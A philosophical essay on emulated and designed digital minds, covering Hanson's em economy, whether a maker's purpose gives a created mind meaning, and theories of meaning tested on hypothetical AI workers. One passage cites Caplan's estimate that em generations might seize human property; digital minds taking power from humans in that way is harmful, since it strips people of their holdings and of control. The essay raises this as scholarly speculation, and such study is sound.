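# What emulated and designed minds exist for: purpose, meaning and the value of a world of digital workers

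## Emulated minds, designed minds and three meanings of "for"

An emulated mind is a person copied into software, and a designed mind is one whose character and wants somebody chose. Nobody has built an emulated mind, and people dispute whether any existing AI system counts as a designed one. Philosophers and economists have written about both, partly because either kind could do jobs. Whoever paid for the computer would usually want work in return. A mind made on those terms raises old questions about purpose in an unusually literal form: whether the job is the point of its life, whether that life is a good one to have, and whether anyone should want a world full of such workers.

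### Copying a brain and designing a mind

The standard description of the copying technology comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by the Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Technicians scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom call this emulation rather than simulation because it reproduces the internal causal steps that lead to outward results, not just the results. A chatbot trained on a dead woman's letters might simulate her conversation, but an emulation of her would have to pass through the states that her brain would have passed through. It need not match her moment for moment, since noise alone would make two runs of the same brain drift apart, but it has to stay within the range of what she might have done.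 The economist Robin Hanson shortens "emulation" to "em" in *The Age of Em* (2016).

On Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis, builders could copy a brain without understanding how its parts produce intelligence. They would need a complete record of the parts and the local rules by which those parts change from one moment to the next. This explains a limit Hanson places on his ems. Complex brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully reorganise one beyond a small set of tweaks. An em therefore starts with the original person's memories, tastes and attachments, including any its employer does not want.

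The maker of a designed mind has no original to copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the choices this allows. An engineer could leave out the boredom and tolerance that evolution gave humans, which make repeated pleasures weaker. An engineer could also choose what the mind wants. Its only desire might be for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for somebody to press a particular red button at least once, whereas a mind scanned from a human brain would want other things too.

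An employer who needs a contented filing clerk must either find a human being who likes filing and copy her as an em, or order a designed mind that has both the skill and the liking. The line between the two kinds of mind is not sharp. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's work points out that even modest tweaks to an em might include a stimulant effect confined to a few brain regions, or a switch that lets the boss control the worker's reward centre. Enough tweaks of that kind would turn the em into a designed mind that has the memories of the person it was copied from.

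Building such a mind would not by itself settle whether it feels anything. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that researchers might know every component of a brain and still gain no insight into how it gives rise to consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom simply assume that an AI with the right architecture could be conscious. This discussion assumes the same, and also that an em thinks and feels as the original did and that a designed mind has experiences of its own. For existing systems, the assumption is far from established. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) calls digital minds "for now, largely hypothetical". Current AI systems may be moral patients (beings whose interests count in their own right), but on Shiller's account only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

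### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's book gives the most detailed picture of what a society of such workers might look like, and many of the later puzzles about purpose are easiest to state using its scenario. Hanson assumes that emulation is cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard results from economics and the other sciences to describe a whole society.

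Ems can be copied, so once one em has learned a trade, any number of copies can start work already trained, whereas each human has to learn it separately. Slate Star Codex imagines Google filling a thousand vacancies for Ruby programmers by finding one very good, very hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. Skilled labour, which has always been scarce, becomes as plentiful as the machines that run it.

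If a copy earns its employer more than the rent on its hardware, someone can profit by making another. Competition among the copies then pushes wages down until they are close to that rent. Hanson expects that about 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs, with about 1,000 useful mental tweaks available, would be enough to bring almost all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar result for digital minds in general. If production continues until wages equal the cost of one more mind, natural resources become the limit and pay could fall towards machine subsistence, which may be too little to keep a human alive.

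This poverty is odd because Hanson's ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain, and they spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. But he expects them to work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it, which leaves little free time.

Because of the same competition, most emulations would be copies of a small number of people. An employer who can have any number of copies of the best accountant has little use for the second best. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a "clan", and he expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members would be about as elite as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and would tend to be conscientious, calm and fond of work.

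Most of these copies would not last long. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most em work. A spur is a copy made at the start of a working day, or for a task of an hour or so, and then retired or ended. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, at the price of losing whatever the copy learned. Slate Star Codex works through the case of a surgeon who has one full night's sleep. The hospital saves her in that rested state, runs a copy until it tires, deletes it, and starts another from the saved state. Nobody in the hospital ever pays for a second night. (Hanson's ems regard the end of a spur as something closer to forgetting than to dying.)

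Biological humans are marginal in this world. They are too slow to earn wages, so they live on what they own. Those who own something could do well, because Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, savings that kept pace would double thirteen times in a year, growing about eight-thousandfold. The human share of all wealth still falls. Hanson calls it a "reasonable hope" that humans would become something like retirees, whom the working population seldom robs.

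The economist Bryan Caplan, in an exchange with Hanson at Econlib (2016), was not reassured by this, because ems live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance per human year is around 40 per cent, assuming about a hundred em generations in that year. Hanson replied that he had offered only a hope, and that he could say little about what comes after the em era, which he expects to last a year or two in human time.

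Hanson, as quoted by Slate Star Codex, expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations given his key assumptions, and at least 10 per cent without them. These figures are a modest claim about how often the analysis would help someone in the future, not the probability that an em world arrives, so the forecast is better read as a scenario than as a finding.

Caplan gave reasons to go lower in another post at Econlib (2016). He argued that the whole analysis depends on which people get copied, and that no standard theory answers this. He thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find and treat them as slaves, in which case at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details are wrong. Hanson replies to the worry about slavery that owning a worker would bring little extra profit if she would do the job anyway for the price of her electricity. That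 is a decent point about motive, but it doesn't address who gets copied.

The other weak point is the order of events. Hanson expects ems to arrive while AI built by other means is still less than halfway to human-level ability. Slate Star Codex objects that engineers usually get a machine working before they understand the biology, and that the first aeroplane did not flap its wings. The objection still has force. Shiller, writing in late 2025, cites forecasts of artificial general intelligence within a few years. If those forecasts are right, the first digital workers will be designed minds, and ems will come later, if at all.

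This matters less for philosophy than it might seem. Whether a copy that lasts an hour has anything to live for is a good question even if no firm ever makes such a copy. The scenario is useful because it describes such cases in definite terms, including prices.

### Three questions in one

Suppose a law firm employs Ana, the em of a contracts lawyer. At nine o'clock the firm makes a spur of Ana to search a long lease for a hidden liability. At ten the spur reports what she has found, and the firm ends her. What was the spur for?

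The obvious answer is that Ana was for checking the lease. This is her assigned purpose, which is what her maker intended her to do, and one could confirm it by reading the firm's instructions. The answer would have been the same for a simple search program with no inner life, so we should doubt that it tells us much about Ana.

One might instead ask what Ana has reason to live for during her hour. She remembers law school, and she may care about her brother, about the tenant whom a bad clause would ruin, or simply about doing careful work. The firm's intention may also become one of her reasons, but how it does so needs to be explained.

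A person can have duties to perform and still lack a sense of purpose. In 1791 Maria von Herbert, an Austrian student of Immanuel Kant's philosophy, wrote to him after the end of a love affair. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) reprints parts of her letters. She complained that the demands of morality were too easy and said she would gladly do twice as much. But nothing attracted her, and she asked Kant for something to get the "intolerable emptiness" out of her soul. Giving her another task, such as checking a lease, would not have answered that request unless she came to care about leases.

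Another question is what reason there is for minds like Ana's to exist at all. Someone must answer it before her life begins, when deciding whether to make her or a billion more like her. Knowing what Ana has reason to live for does not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) distinguishes what is good for someone from what is good as such. If John is a villain, his health is good for him, but one may still deny that it makes the world better. Similarly, an hour could be good for Ana even if creating her was not a good thing. Conversely, a mind might live wretchedly, with nothing it cared about, while doing work that saved a city.

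In ordinary speech, it is easy to slip from one of these questions to the next. Someone might say that the firm made Ana to check leases, so checking leases is what her life is about, so it is good that there are lease-checkers, with each "so" moving to a different question. The same mistake can lead us to infer that a life is trivial because the work it was created for is trivial, but a human example shows that this doesn't follow. Some parents have had children to get more help on the farm, and few of us would say that those children's lives were therefore about the harvest.

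These distinctions are harder to maintain for designed minds than for ems. Ana's wants existed before the firm had any use for them. The maker of the mind that wants the red button pressed may have intended it to press the button, and so given it that desire and no other. What the mind cares about then matches what the maker intends because the maker designed it that way. Whether this gives the mind a good reason to press the button is a further question.

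### Two distinctions in value

Saying that one thing is for another often means that its value lies in what it leads to. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1996; first published 1983) argues that people conflate two contrasts that they should keep apart.

One contrast is between final and instrumental goods, or ends and means. We value an end for its own sake and a means for the sake of something else. Money is the standard example of a means, because a sensible person wants it for what it will buy.

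The other contrast concerns where a thing's goodness comes from. An intrinsically good thing has its goodness in itself, while an extrinsically good thing gets it from some other source. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want a mink coat will not swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka keeps out the cold better, so they seem to want the coat for its own sake. Yet the coat would be worth nothing without human bodies that get cold, an economy and a set of social symbols. If Korsgaard is right, the coat's value is final, because the coat is good as an end, but also extrinsic, because its goodness comes from outside it.

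Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the coat's supposed final value depends on its usefulness against the cold, which in turn depends on the value of something else, such as being warm. But a thing whose value depends on the value of something else is not valuable for its own sake, so Tucker concludes that the coat has sentimental value at most. This seems to me a strong objection to the example.

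 It does less damage to the distinction, and Tucker allows that there may be other ways to defend final value that comes from outside.

Langton proposes an amendment that matters more for minds made to work. Korsgaard treats "instrumental" as a description of how we value a thing, but Langton argues that it also describes a way in which things have value, whatever anyone thinks of them. Penicillin, for example, could cure infections for millennia before anybody valued it for doing so. How people value a thing can therefore differ from the value it has. A miser loves money for its own sake although its value is instrumental, and a schemer treats a person who has value in herself as a mere means.

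The law firm may value Ana only for the lease she checks, but its reason for making her does not show that she is worth only what she produces. Her work has instrumental value if it saves the client from a bad bargain, and she may also have final value, since a being can have both.

Final value is the value something has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the value it has because of what it leads to, whether or not anyone notices. Many authors call final value "intrinsic value"; Tucker lists Shelly Kagan and Thomas Hurka among them. Reading their "intrinsic" as "final" is usually harmless, but not when the source of a mind's value is in dispute. If somebody claims that the millionth copy of Ana is worth less than the first because 999,999 others already exist, they are treating her value as extrinsic, since it depends partly on something outside her. It could still be value that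 she has for her own sake.

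## Whether a maker's purpose becomes the purpose of the mind it made

The law firm knew what it wanted from its spur of Ana when it made her, but that doesn't settle whether it also gave her something to live for. Most of the philosophers who have discussed this question were asking about God, who on the traditional view created human beings for a purpose. Many of their arguments still work, and a few work better, if we replace God with a firm that orders minds to a specification.

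### The paper-knife

The French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, contrasts people with a paper-knife. An artisan who makes a paper-knife already knows what it is for and how to produce it. Sartre calls this prior conception the knife's essence, so its essence comes before its existence. He thinks that religious people usually picture God as an artisan who makes each person according to a conception of man. The atheists of the eighteenth century rejected God but kept this conception, which they called human nature. Sartre rejects both, and argues that if nobody conceived of us in advance, a person first exists and only "defines himself afterwards", by what he does.

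Suppose the law firm replaces Ana with a designed mind, Leo, and orders him with a sound knowledge of property law, great patience and a liking for finding mistakes. Leo's essence, in Sartre's sense, is in a file before Leo exists, which makes him like the paper-knife. But Sartre also says that a person has more dignity than a stone or a table, because a person moves towards a future and is aware of doing so. Leo does that too, since we are assuming that he is conscious and can plan. Sartre's contrast doesn't allow for something like Leo, who has both a blueprint and a future to decide about.

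Sartre denies that people share a nature, on the grounds that no God exists who could have thought one up beforehand. That reason fails for Leo, whose engineers conceived of him in some detail. But the lecture contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on whether there is a maker. Sartre recalls the angel who ordered Abraham to sacrifice his son. Abraham had to decide for himself whether the voice was really an angel's. By the end of the lecture, Sartre says that God's existence would make no difference to his view. Leo has better evidence of his maker's wishes than Abraham had, because he can look up the invoice. But even if he were certain what the firm wanted from him, he would still have to decide whether to do it.

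Sartre overstates how much about a person is undetermined at the start when he says that a person is nothing to begin with and is responsible even for his passions. People begin with a good deal, such as hunger and a need for company. Leo begins with more, because an engineer picked his passions with a job in view, and it would be harsh to hold him responsible for them. A narrower claim still holds, that the specification can determine what Leo wants at the start without determining what he ought to do about it.

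### Baier's objection

The philosopher Kurt Baier thought that telling a person what he is for was an insult. His target was the Christian idea that God made us for a purpose. In a passage from 1957, which Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, quotes at length, Baier observes that we do not run down a dog when we say that it is neither a sheepdog nor a watchdog. But if a guest at a garden party asks a man in livery "What are you for?", the guest puts him on the level of "a gadget, a domestic animal, or perhaps a slave". The argument behind the example is roughly this:

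1. To give a person a purpose, in the sense in which a sheepdog has one, is to allot him his tasks and goals.
2. Whoever allots a person's goals implies that his own wishes and aspirations count for little or nothing.
3. To treat a person's wishes in that way is to treat him merely as a means.
4. Treating a person merely as a means degrades him.
5. So giving a person a purpose degrades him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), some critics also hold that if God degraded us by assigning us a purpose, that degradation would prevent us from getting any meaning out of fulfilling it.

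Baier objects to the suggestion that the man in livery does not exist for his own sake. Metz explains why two quick replies fail to answer this objection. The first is that the purpose is good for the person who has it, but this only adds paternalism to the insult. The second is that we often regard people as useful without disrespect, for example when we ask a stranger what he does for a living. That is true, but it does not address whether the man exists for his own sake.

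In his own reply, Metz in effect rejects premise 2, on the grounds that a maker can assign a purpose by asking. He imagines God telling someone that she exists because God would like there to be a moral person, that nobody can force a free being to be moral, and that God is therefore asking her to adopt this aim as her own. Similarly, a father might tell his adult daughter that he raised her so that there would be one more good person in the world, and that he hopes she will share this aim. He is appealing to her wishes rather than disregarding them.

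This seems to me enough to defeat Baier's argument as a general claim about assigned purposes.

It is less help in Leo's case, because the daughter in Metz's example has reason to be a good person whatever her father hoped, whereas nobody has a standing reason to check leases. Metz is more hesitant about parents who have a child because they want a musician in the family or a worker on the farm. He allows that creating a child from that motive might be disrespectful, even if the parents never push her towards music or farm work. He rejects only the sweeping principle that one may never create a rational being for any purpose except that it pursue purposes of its own. This leaves both the musician's case and Leo's undecided.

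### Which designs leave room for an offer

Metz also sets limits on how a maker may ask, and these apply fairly directly to a firm. One is that the maker must not coerce. Metz thinks a threat can be respectful when it is incidental to just punishment, though he excludes eternal damnation because no finite act deserves it. A firm that threatens to delete Leo for refusing to read leases is using the threat to get work out of him, since he has done nothing wrong that it could be punishing.

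The maker also must not exploit the mind it makes. We would call it exploitation to offer a starving person food in exchange for a kidney, but Metz doubts that we would say so if the food were offered in return for part-time work at a soup kitchen. He thinks we most naturally call an offer exploitative when its purpose is to degrade or harm the person who receives it. By that test, the firm may offer Leo time on its servers in return for checking leases, since the work is not degrading.

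But Metz's comparison leaves out who caused the hunger. If the man offering the soup-kitchen job had first taken the hungry person's food, we would think much worse of him. The firm created Leo with a need for servers, and it controls those servers. Parents also create needy beings, but we expect them to feed a child whether or not the child works.

Now suppose the firm asks politely and will keep Leo running whatever he answers. If the engineers gave him only one desire, to check leases, the politeness makes no difference, because the firm settled his answer before it asked. Metz discusses the same difficulty in theology. God might arrange the laws of nature so that we "necessarily freely choose" what God wants, but many thinkers find this contradictory, and Metz concludes that believers in an assigned purpose should hold that we could really have refused. Philosophers who think a free choice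 can be determined will disagree, but even they can distinguish a mind that weighs the request from one in which nothing could count against it.

A design cannot itself be an offer, because nobody exists yet to receive it, but it can leave room for an offer later. Leo gets a real offer if he also cares about chess and about the tenants, if he learns the truth about why the firm ordered him, and if he can take other work without losing his servers. A strong liking for leases need not spoil this. The children of violinists often like the violin, and some of them still choose other careers. The liking becomes a problem as it crowds out everything that could outweigh it, and there is no obvious point at which to draw a line.

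Epoché Magazine's *Is it Morally Permissible to Create AI Androids Merely to Serve us?* (2024) applies Baier's passage to conscious androids like those in the television series *Humans*. The essay expresses doubt that Baier's objection succeeds against God, but argues that human makers would wrong such androids by creating them merely to serve us, because persons have an absolute right not to be used as mere means. Since this argument covers only androids created merely to serve, it may not apply at all to a firm that wants its leases checked and also cares how Leo's life goes. The essay also considers a utilitarian reply, in which a thousand androids free billions of people from drudgery, and raises the question of whether we would accept the same reasoning from androids who outnumbered us.

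That dispute is about the ethics of making willing servants, and it bears less on purpose than one might expect. Even if the firm wronged Leo by making him, the wrong lies in how the firm acted and doesn't make his work worthless. Some parents have conceived a child partly so that she could give bone marrow to a sick brother. Someone who thinks they shouldn't have done so can still accept that the girl may later count the transplant among the best things she ever took part in. So it takes a further argument to get from degradation to meaninglessness, and Baier's passage doesn't contain one.

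### Food for travellers

Even a respectful maker could have a plan that gives nobody anything to live for. Swinburne (2016), in *The Meaning of Life*, distinguishes the question "What purpose did anyone have in making humans?" from the question of what would give human lives meaning. Swinburne believes in life after death, so atheists are not the only people who draw this distinction.

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether we would be satisfied with just any part in God's plan. *The meaning of life*, a chapter in a 2001 book about Nozick, quotes two of the parts he had in mind: "fixing a mildly annoying leaky faucet", and providing food for passing intergalactic travellers "who were important". Even though feeding the travellers would serve God's purpose and be of real use to important beings, it would still not be what people hope to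 hear when they ask what their lives are for.

Thomas Nagel considers a close parallel in "The Absurd" (1971), in which we learn that breeders developed the human race for its meat. He gives two reasons why this would not give our lives meaning. We would still not know whether the breeders' own lives had any point, and even if our role made us matter to them, it is unclear how it would make our lives matter to us. Nagel grants that religious service is usually different, because believers expect to share in God's glory, while a chicken does not share in the glory of the dish it becomes.

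The food cases are a little unfair because the people in them die. The leaky tap is a better test for Leo, since mending it harms nobody, and our reaction to it is weaker. Plenty of people enjoy mending taps, and someone might reasonably count it among the useful things she has done. But it seems wrong for mending a tap to be the whole point of a life. So these examples show that having a part in someone else's plan is not enough to give a life a point, though it may still contribute.

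The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if serving as food won't do, then even God's purpose has to meet some standard outside itself. The same goes for the firm's purpose. If checking the lease is worth doing because a bad clause would ruin the tenant, Leo has that reason whether or not the firm meant him to have it. The firm's sincere wish that he check the lease does little to make the work worthwhile if the lease is a forgery that nobody will ever rely on.

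A defender of assigned purposes might answer that God is a special case. Metz tentatively argues that if only God can give our lives meaning, this must be because God has features found nowhere in nature, such as being outside time, and that a being outside time could hardly have purposes at all. Even if theologians can answer this argument, the special case would not cover engineers, who have purposes but none of these features. If an engineer's wish alone could make Leo's life meaningful, it is hard to see why Leo's own wish could not.

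Some religious thinkers also value having a maker because without one our lives would be accidents. Leo has written proof that he was made on purpose. But his existence still depended on a budget, since the firm might have bought a cheaper model that year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about God's arbitrary will. It also reports the view that a created life has meaning in the way a work of art does. But then all such lives would be equally meaningful, whatever anyone did with them. A thousand copies of Leo would have all their meaning as soon as they were made, before any of them had opened a lease.

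### Function without a maker

Aristotle discusses what a being is for without referring to a maker. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that where a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a flute-player's good lies in playing well. He thinks it would be odd if carpenters, shoemakers, eyes and hands all had functions and a human being had none. He looks for the human function in what only humans do. Plants also take in food and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive, which leaves the active use of reason. He concludes that the human good is a whole life of using reason well, which for him means in accordance with the virtues.

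The argument's steps are easy to object to. Perhaps carpenters have functions only because other people want tables. Elaborate cruelty is also distinctive of human beings, but nobody's good lies in being excellent at it. Still, the argument gives us a sense of "function" that differs from a maker's intention, because it starts from what a being is able to do. Breeders wanted pugs to have flat faces, and by their standard a flat-faced pug is a good pug. But many of these dogs struggle to breathe, so the trait the breeders wanted is bad for the dogs.

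The firm would no doubt like Leo to belong to the kind "lease-checker", so that his good would consist in checking leases, but giving him that label doesn't determine what kind of being he is. Anyone who can understand a lease can also follow an argument, learn some history and ask whether a clause is fair. On Aristotle's approach, Leo's good would lie in using those powers well, and checking leases would be at most one way of doing so. The engineers have some influence over what is good for him because they choose which powers he gets, but something isn't good for him just because they want it.

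Aristotle himself did not keep to this distinction. In the *Politics* he describes a slave as a living tool, and remarks that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. He then claims that some people are slaves by nature. They can understand reasoning when others offer it but cannot deliberate for themselves, so he thinks a life under a master is good for them. Greek households already wanted obedient labour, and Aristotle attributed to the labourers a nature that suited the role. Parts of his own text count against his claim. He says that a master rules mainly for the master's benefit and only incidentally for the slave's, and he recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward, which would make little sense as an incentive for people who could not plan.

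No human being fits Aristotle's description of a natural slave, but an engineer might build a mind that does. It could follow reasons but not set its own aims. Aristotle might be right that such a mind needs guidance. But it would need guidance for its own sake, as a child does, which is a reason to give it a guardian. That need doesn't justify an owner guiding it for profit, especially an owner who had it built without the ability to set its own aims.

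### Evolution and the maker who means it

Natural selection shaped human bodies and desires by preserving whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins describes us as machines created by our genes, but says we can rebel against them. Couples who use contraception do this, and few people think they are neglecting a duty or missing the point of their lives. This suggests a parity argument. If being shaped by selection for reproduction does not oblige us to live for reproduction, then being designed to check leases does not oblige Leo to live for checking leases.

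Natural selection had no purpose for the childless couple to disregard, whereas the firm does want its leases checked. To see whether this difference matters, we can add an intention to the couple's case and keep everything else the same. Suppose we discovered that Nagel's breeders existed, but had bred us for large families rather than for meat. The breeders would be disappointed in childless couples, but that would not put the couples at fault.

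What a creature needs and cares about depends on how it turned out, whatever its maker intended. Shepherds bred collies to herd, and a collie shut up in a flat is usually miserable, so its owner has good reason to give it something to chase. If the shepherds had been trying to breed a quiet lapdog and had produced the same collie by mistake, it would need just as much exercise. Similarly, if engineers set out to build a mind that checks leases and accidentally built one that cares only for hymn tunes, the engineers' intention would give it no reason to check leases.

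A maker's intentions do make some difference, because a maker can interact with Leo in ways that natural selection cannot. The firm can ask him for help, and he can promise to give it. The firm may also know better than he does which work is worth doing, and then its plan is evidence for him, much as a doctor's advice is. But in these cases Leo's reason comes from the request, the promise or the expertise, and a stranger who had no part in making him could give him the same reason.

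Gratitude is harder to set aside, since only his makers gave him existence. But they made him for profit, which ordinarily reduces how much gratitude is owed, and even a generous gift calls for some return, not a lifetime of service. Nozick goes further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saying that an existing person has claims even against those who created him in order to violate those claims.

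The parity argument is weaker at another point. Natural selection gave humans a desire for sex and a fondness for babies, but few people strongly want as many descendants as possible, and contraception lets them have sex without reproducing. A competent engineer could design a mind that wants exactly what it was made to achieve. Leo could want the lease checked for its own sake, as Sisyphus might want his stone at the top of the hill if the gods had given him that desire. Leo would then be no more obliged to check leases than we are to reproduce, but he might have nothing else he would rather do.

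## Meaning for a mind built to want its task

In *The meaning of life*, a chapter of *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor imagines a Sisyphus who wants to roll his stone. In the Greek myth, the gods punish Sisyphus by making him push a stone up a hill for ever, and it rolls back down each time he reaches the top. Taylor changes the story in several ways to find out what makes this existence meaningless and what would give it meaning. The Sisyphus who wants his task is in much the same position as a mind designed to want its job.

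### Stones, a temple and a substance in the veins

Taylor argues that Sisyphus's life is meaningless because nothing comes of his work, not because the work is hard. Swapping the stone for a pebble would add no meaning, and neither would a different stone for each climb. Taylor compares Sisyphus to two gangs of prisoners, one of which keeps digging a large hole that the other keeps filling in. He then supposes that the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful and lasting temple. Someone might still say that the temple wasn't worth the labour, but the labour would have a point.

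In another version the stones still roll back, but the gods put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that gives him a compulsive desire to roll them. As soon as he gets one to the top he is restless to start again, and since the gods have promised that he can go on for ever, he thinks he is in heaven. Taylor at first insists that this existence has gained "not the least shred of meaningfulness". The gods have changed only how Sisyphus feels about it, and they used a drug to do so without giving him any reason to feel differently.

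By the end of the chapter, Taylor prefers this Sisyphus to the temple-builder. One of his reasons is that nothing anyone builds lasts. Glow-worms in the caves of New Zealand lie in the dark for months catching insects, turn into adults that cannot eat and that die within a day or two, and leave eggs that repeat the cycle. Taylor thinks human families and nations are not so different. His other reason is that even an everlasting temple would disappoint its builder. Once Sisyphus had finished it, he would have nothing to do for eternity except look at it, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". Migrating birds would be no better off in a cage with plenty of food, because flying is what matters to them. Taylor concludes that meaning comes "from within us", from having something to do and the will to do it.

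Neither reason is very convincing. An achievement can have a point without lasting forever. A doctor who cures a child of malaria has done something worthwhile even though the child will die of something else at eighty. And if Sisyphus would be bored after finishing the temple, he could start another, so the prospect of boredom is no argument for rolling stones to no purpose. Some workers, such as spurs, could not suffer this boredom at all, because a spur's hour of work can lead to something, such as a finished report, without leaving it an eternity to fill.

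Taylor is more convincing about the worker's own interest. If Sisyphus cared nothing for temples, he could build a magnificent one and still find every day of it empty. But it doesn't follow that interest is all he needs, and Taylor later gave up that view. His article *The Meaning of Life (III)* holds that lives are meaningful only if they are creative, and no amount of enthusiasm would make stone-rolling creative.

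### Three theories

Taylor's 1970 view is a form of subjectivism about meaning in life. Subjectivists hold that anything we do gives our lives meaning if we want it or care about it deeply enough.

Objectivists think that only some activities can give a life meaning, and that wanting to do something worthless doesn't make it meaningful. Thaddeus Metz, who defended the idea of a God-given purpose against Baier's charge that it is insulting, is an objectivist. A review of his book *Meaning in Life* (2013) quotes his complaint that subjectivism would let Sisyphus have a meaningful life "merely for having fulfilled a desire to roll a stone". *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* restates his own theory, which holds that people gain meaning by using their reason in ways that support the fundamental conditions of human existence, or that oppose what threatens them. A condition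 is fundamental to the extent that it explains other conditions. Health is a plausible example, since so much else in a life depends on it. Metz also excludes certain kinds of degrading sacrifice on moral grounds.

Metz (2015), in *Précis of Meaning in Life*, describes his subject as what would make "a human person's life meaningful", so we have to extend his theory to cover designed minds. This is easy if the designed mind works on human diseases. It is harder if the mind repairs servers that run other digital minds, since human existence may not depend on those servers. But it would be odd to find meaning in a nurse's work and not in work that keeps other persons alive, so the natural extension is to replace "human existence" in his theory with the existence of persons.

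The third theory combines elements of the other two. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", and the person can act on that attraction. Someone who admires good music but never plays it, supports it or even seeks it out gets little meaning from it. For Wolf, meaning comes from acting on love for things that deserve it, which she distinguishes from pursuing happiness or doing one's moral duty. She stays up all night sewing her daughter's butterfly costume out of love, not because it serves her own interests or because she thinks morality requires it.

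Wolf also considers a simpler combination, which she calls the Bipartite View. On this view, a life is meaningful if the person finds it fulfilling and it contributes to something whose value lies outside her. Wolf rejects this because it treats the two conditions as unrelated, so someone could be fulfilled by one feature of what she does while the value lay in another.

### Three workers

Suppose a firm designs three minds of equal ability. Otto sorts long lists of random numbers, which a program then shuffles and sends back. Nobody uses the results, but Otto loves the work. Clara looks for drugs against river blindness, a parasitic disease, and loves helping people keep their sight. Hugo does the same research just as well and knows what it achieves, but he doesn't care whether anybody keeps their sight. He works for the server time the firm gives him, and would sort numbers on the same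 terms.

The table shows whether each theory implies that the work gives meaning to the worker's life.

| Worker | Subjectivism | Objectivism | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto loves sorting random numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Clara loves curing disease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugo cures disease and is indifferent to it | No | Yes, though perhaps less than for Clara | Little or none |

These verdicts are about the work, but a life can contain other things. If Hugo cares passionately about chess, a subjectivist will say his life gets its meaning from chess.

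Otto is a modern version of the altered Sisyphus, and Wolf thinks such a life lacks something. In her sense, being fulfilled by an activity partly means seeing it as good. Eating a ripe peach can be intensely pleasant, but we wouldn't normally call it fulfilling. So if Sisyphus finds stone-rolling fulfilling, she can imagine only two explanations. Either the drug makes him see something in it that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind so he no longer notices its futility.

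Otto might be deluded or dull in the same way, but an engineer could also build him to know that the lists are useless and enjoy sorting them anyway, as people enjoy popping bubble wrap. Wolf could reply that this is only pleasure. That seems right, but it means that sorting is something Otto reliably enjoys rather than something he has to live for.

Part of Wolf's case does not apply to Otto. She says the drug leaves Sisyphus worse off in at least one respect, since his mind used to be clearer or sharper. Otto has never been any different. A false belief about what he is doing with his life would still be a defect, but he lost nothing by being given it.

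The theories divide differently over Hugo. Wolf imagines that the noise of Sisyphus's stone scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby town, though Sisyphus neither knows nor cares about this. She doubts that this adds any meaning to his life. Hugo knows what his work achieves, so he is more like Wolf's conscripted soldier and assembly-line worker, who may recognise that their work is valuable and still reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning.

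An objectivist could find more meaning in Hugo's life than Metz does. In *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, Nyholm and Rüther (2023) distinguish accounts that tie meaning to good outcomes from accounts that stress the agent's intentions, and they put Metz in the second group. If only outcomes matter, Hugo's work gives his life exactly as much meaning as Clara's work gives hers. If intentions matter too, he still gets some credit because he deliberately looks for drugs that work, even if he does it for pay.

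Hugo's research is certainly valuable because it helps people keep their sight, and that is a good reason to make minds like his. But it is strange to say that a result he doesn't care about gives Hugo something to live for. In this case, the hybrid theory looks better than an objectivism that counts only outcomes.

### What if Clara fails?

Clara passes every test, but she may never find a drug. In the book version of Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the poet and philosopher John Koethe asks whether a project has to succeed to give a life meaning. Wolf replies that success matters but failure is seldom total. A scientist whose main project fails has still taken part in research, and she may have trained students or shown others where not to look. So Clara's failed compounds could still add some meaning to her life if they narrow the search.

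She need not feel cheerful about it either. The philosopher Robert Adams, in the same book, gives the example of Claus von Stauffenberg, who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. On the evening the plot failed, someone who spoke to him thought he looked "indescribably sad". Adams still finds his life deeply meaningful, and Wolf agrees, conceding that "fulfilment" was a misleading word for what she meant. But she keeps the subjective condition. Wolf thinks that if a housewife loves her family but feels dead inside as she goes through her day, her life is less meaningful than it should be.

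So the engineers shouldn't aim to make Clara constantly cheerful. If she cares about the patients, a failed trial should upset her. She would be more pleasant to work with if she were happy with every result, but we might wonder whether she understood what the trial was for.

It would also be a mistake to give Clara a desire for a meaningful life and teach her that curing disease is the way to get one. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly points out in her comment on Wolf that people who work for the love of art do it for the sake of art. Someone who helps his wife because loving her gives his life meaning is focused on himself rather than on her. Clara should likewise want to cure disease for the patients' sake.

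### Is anything missing from Otto's life?

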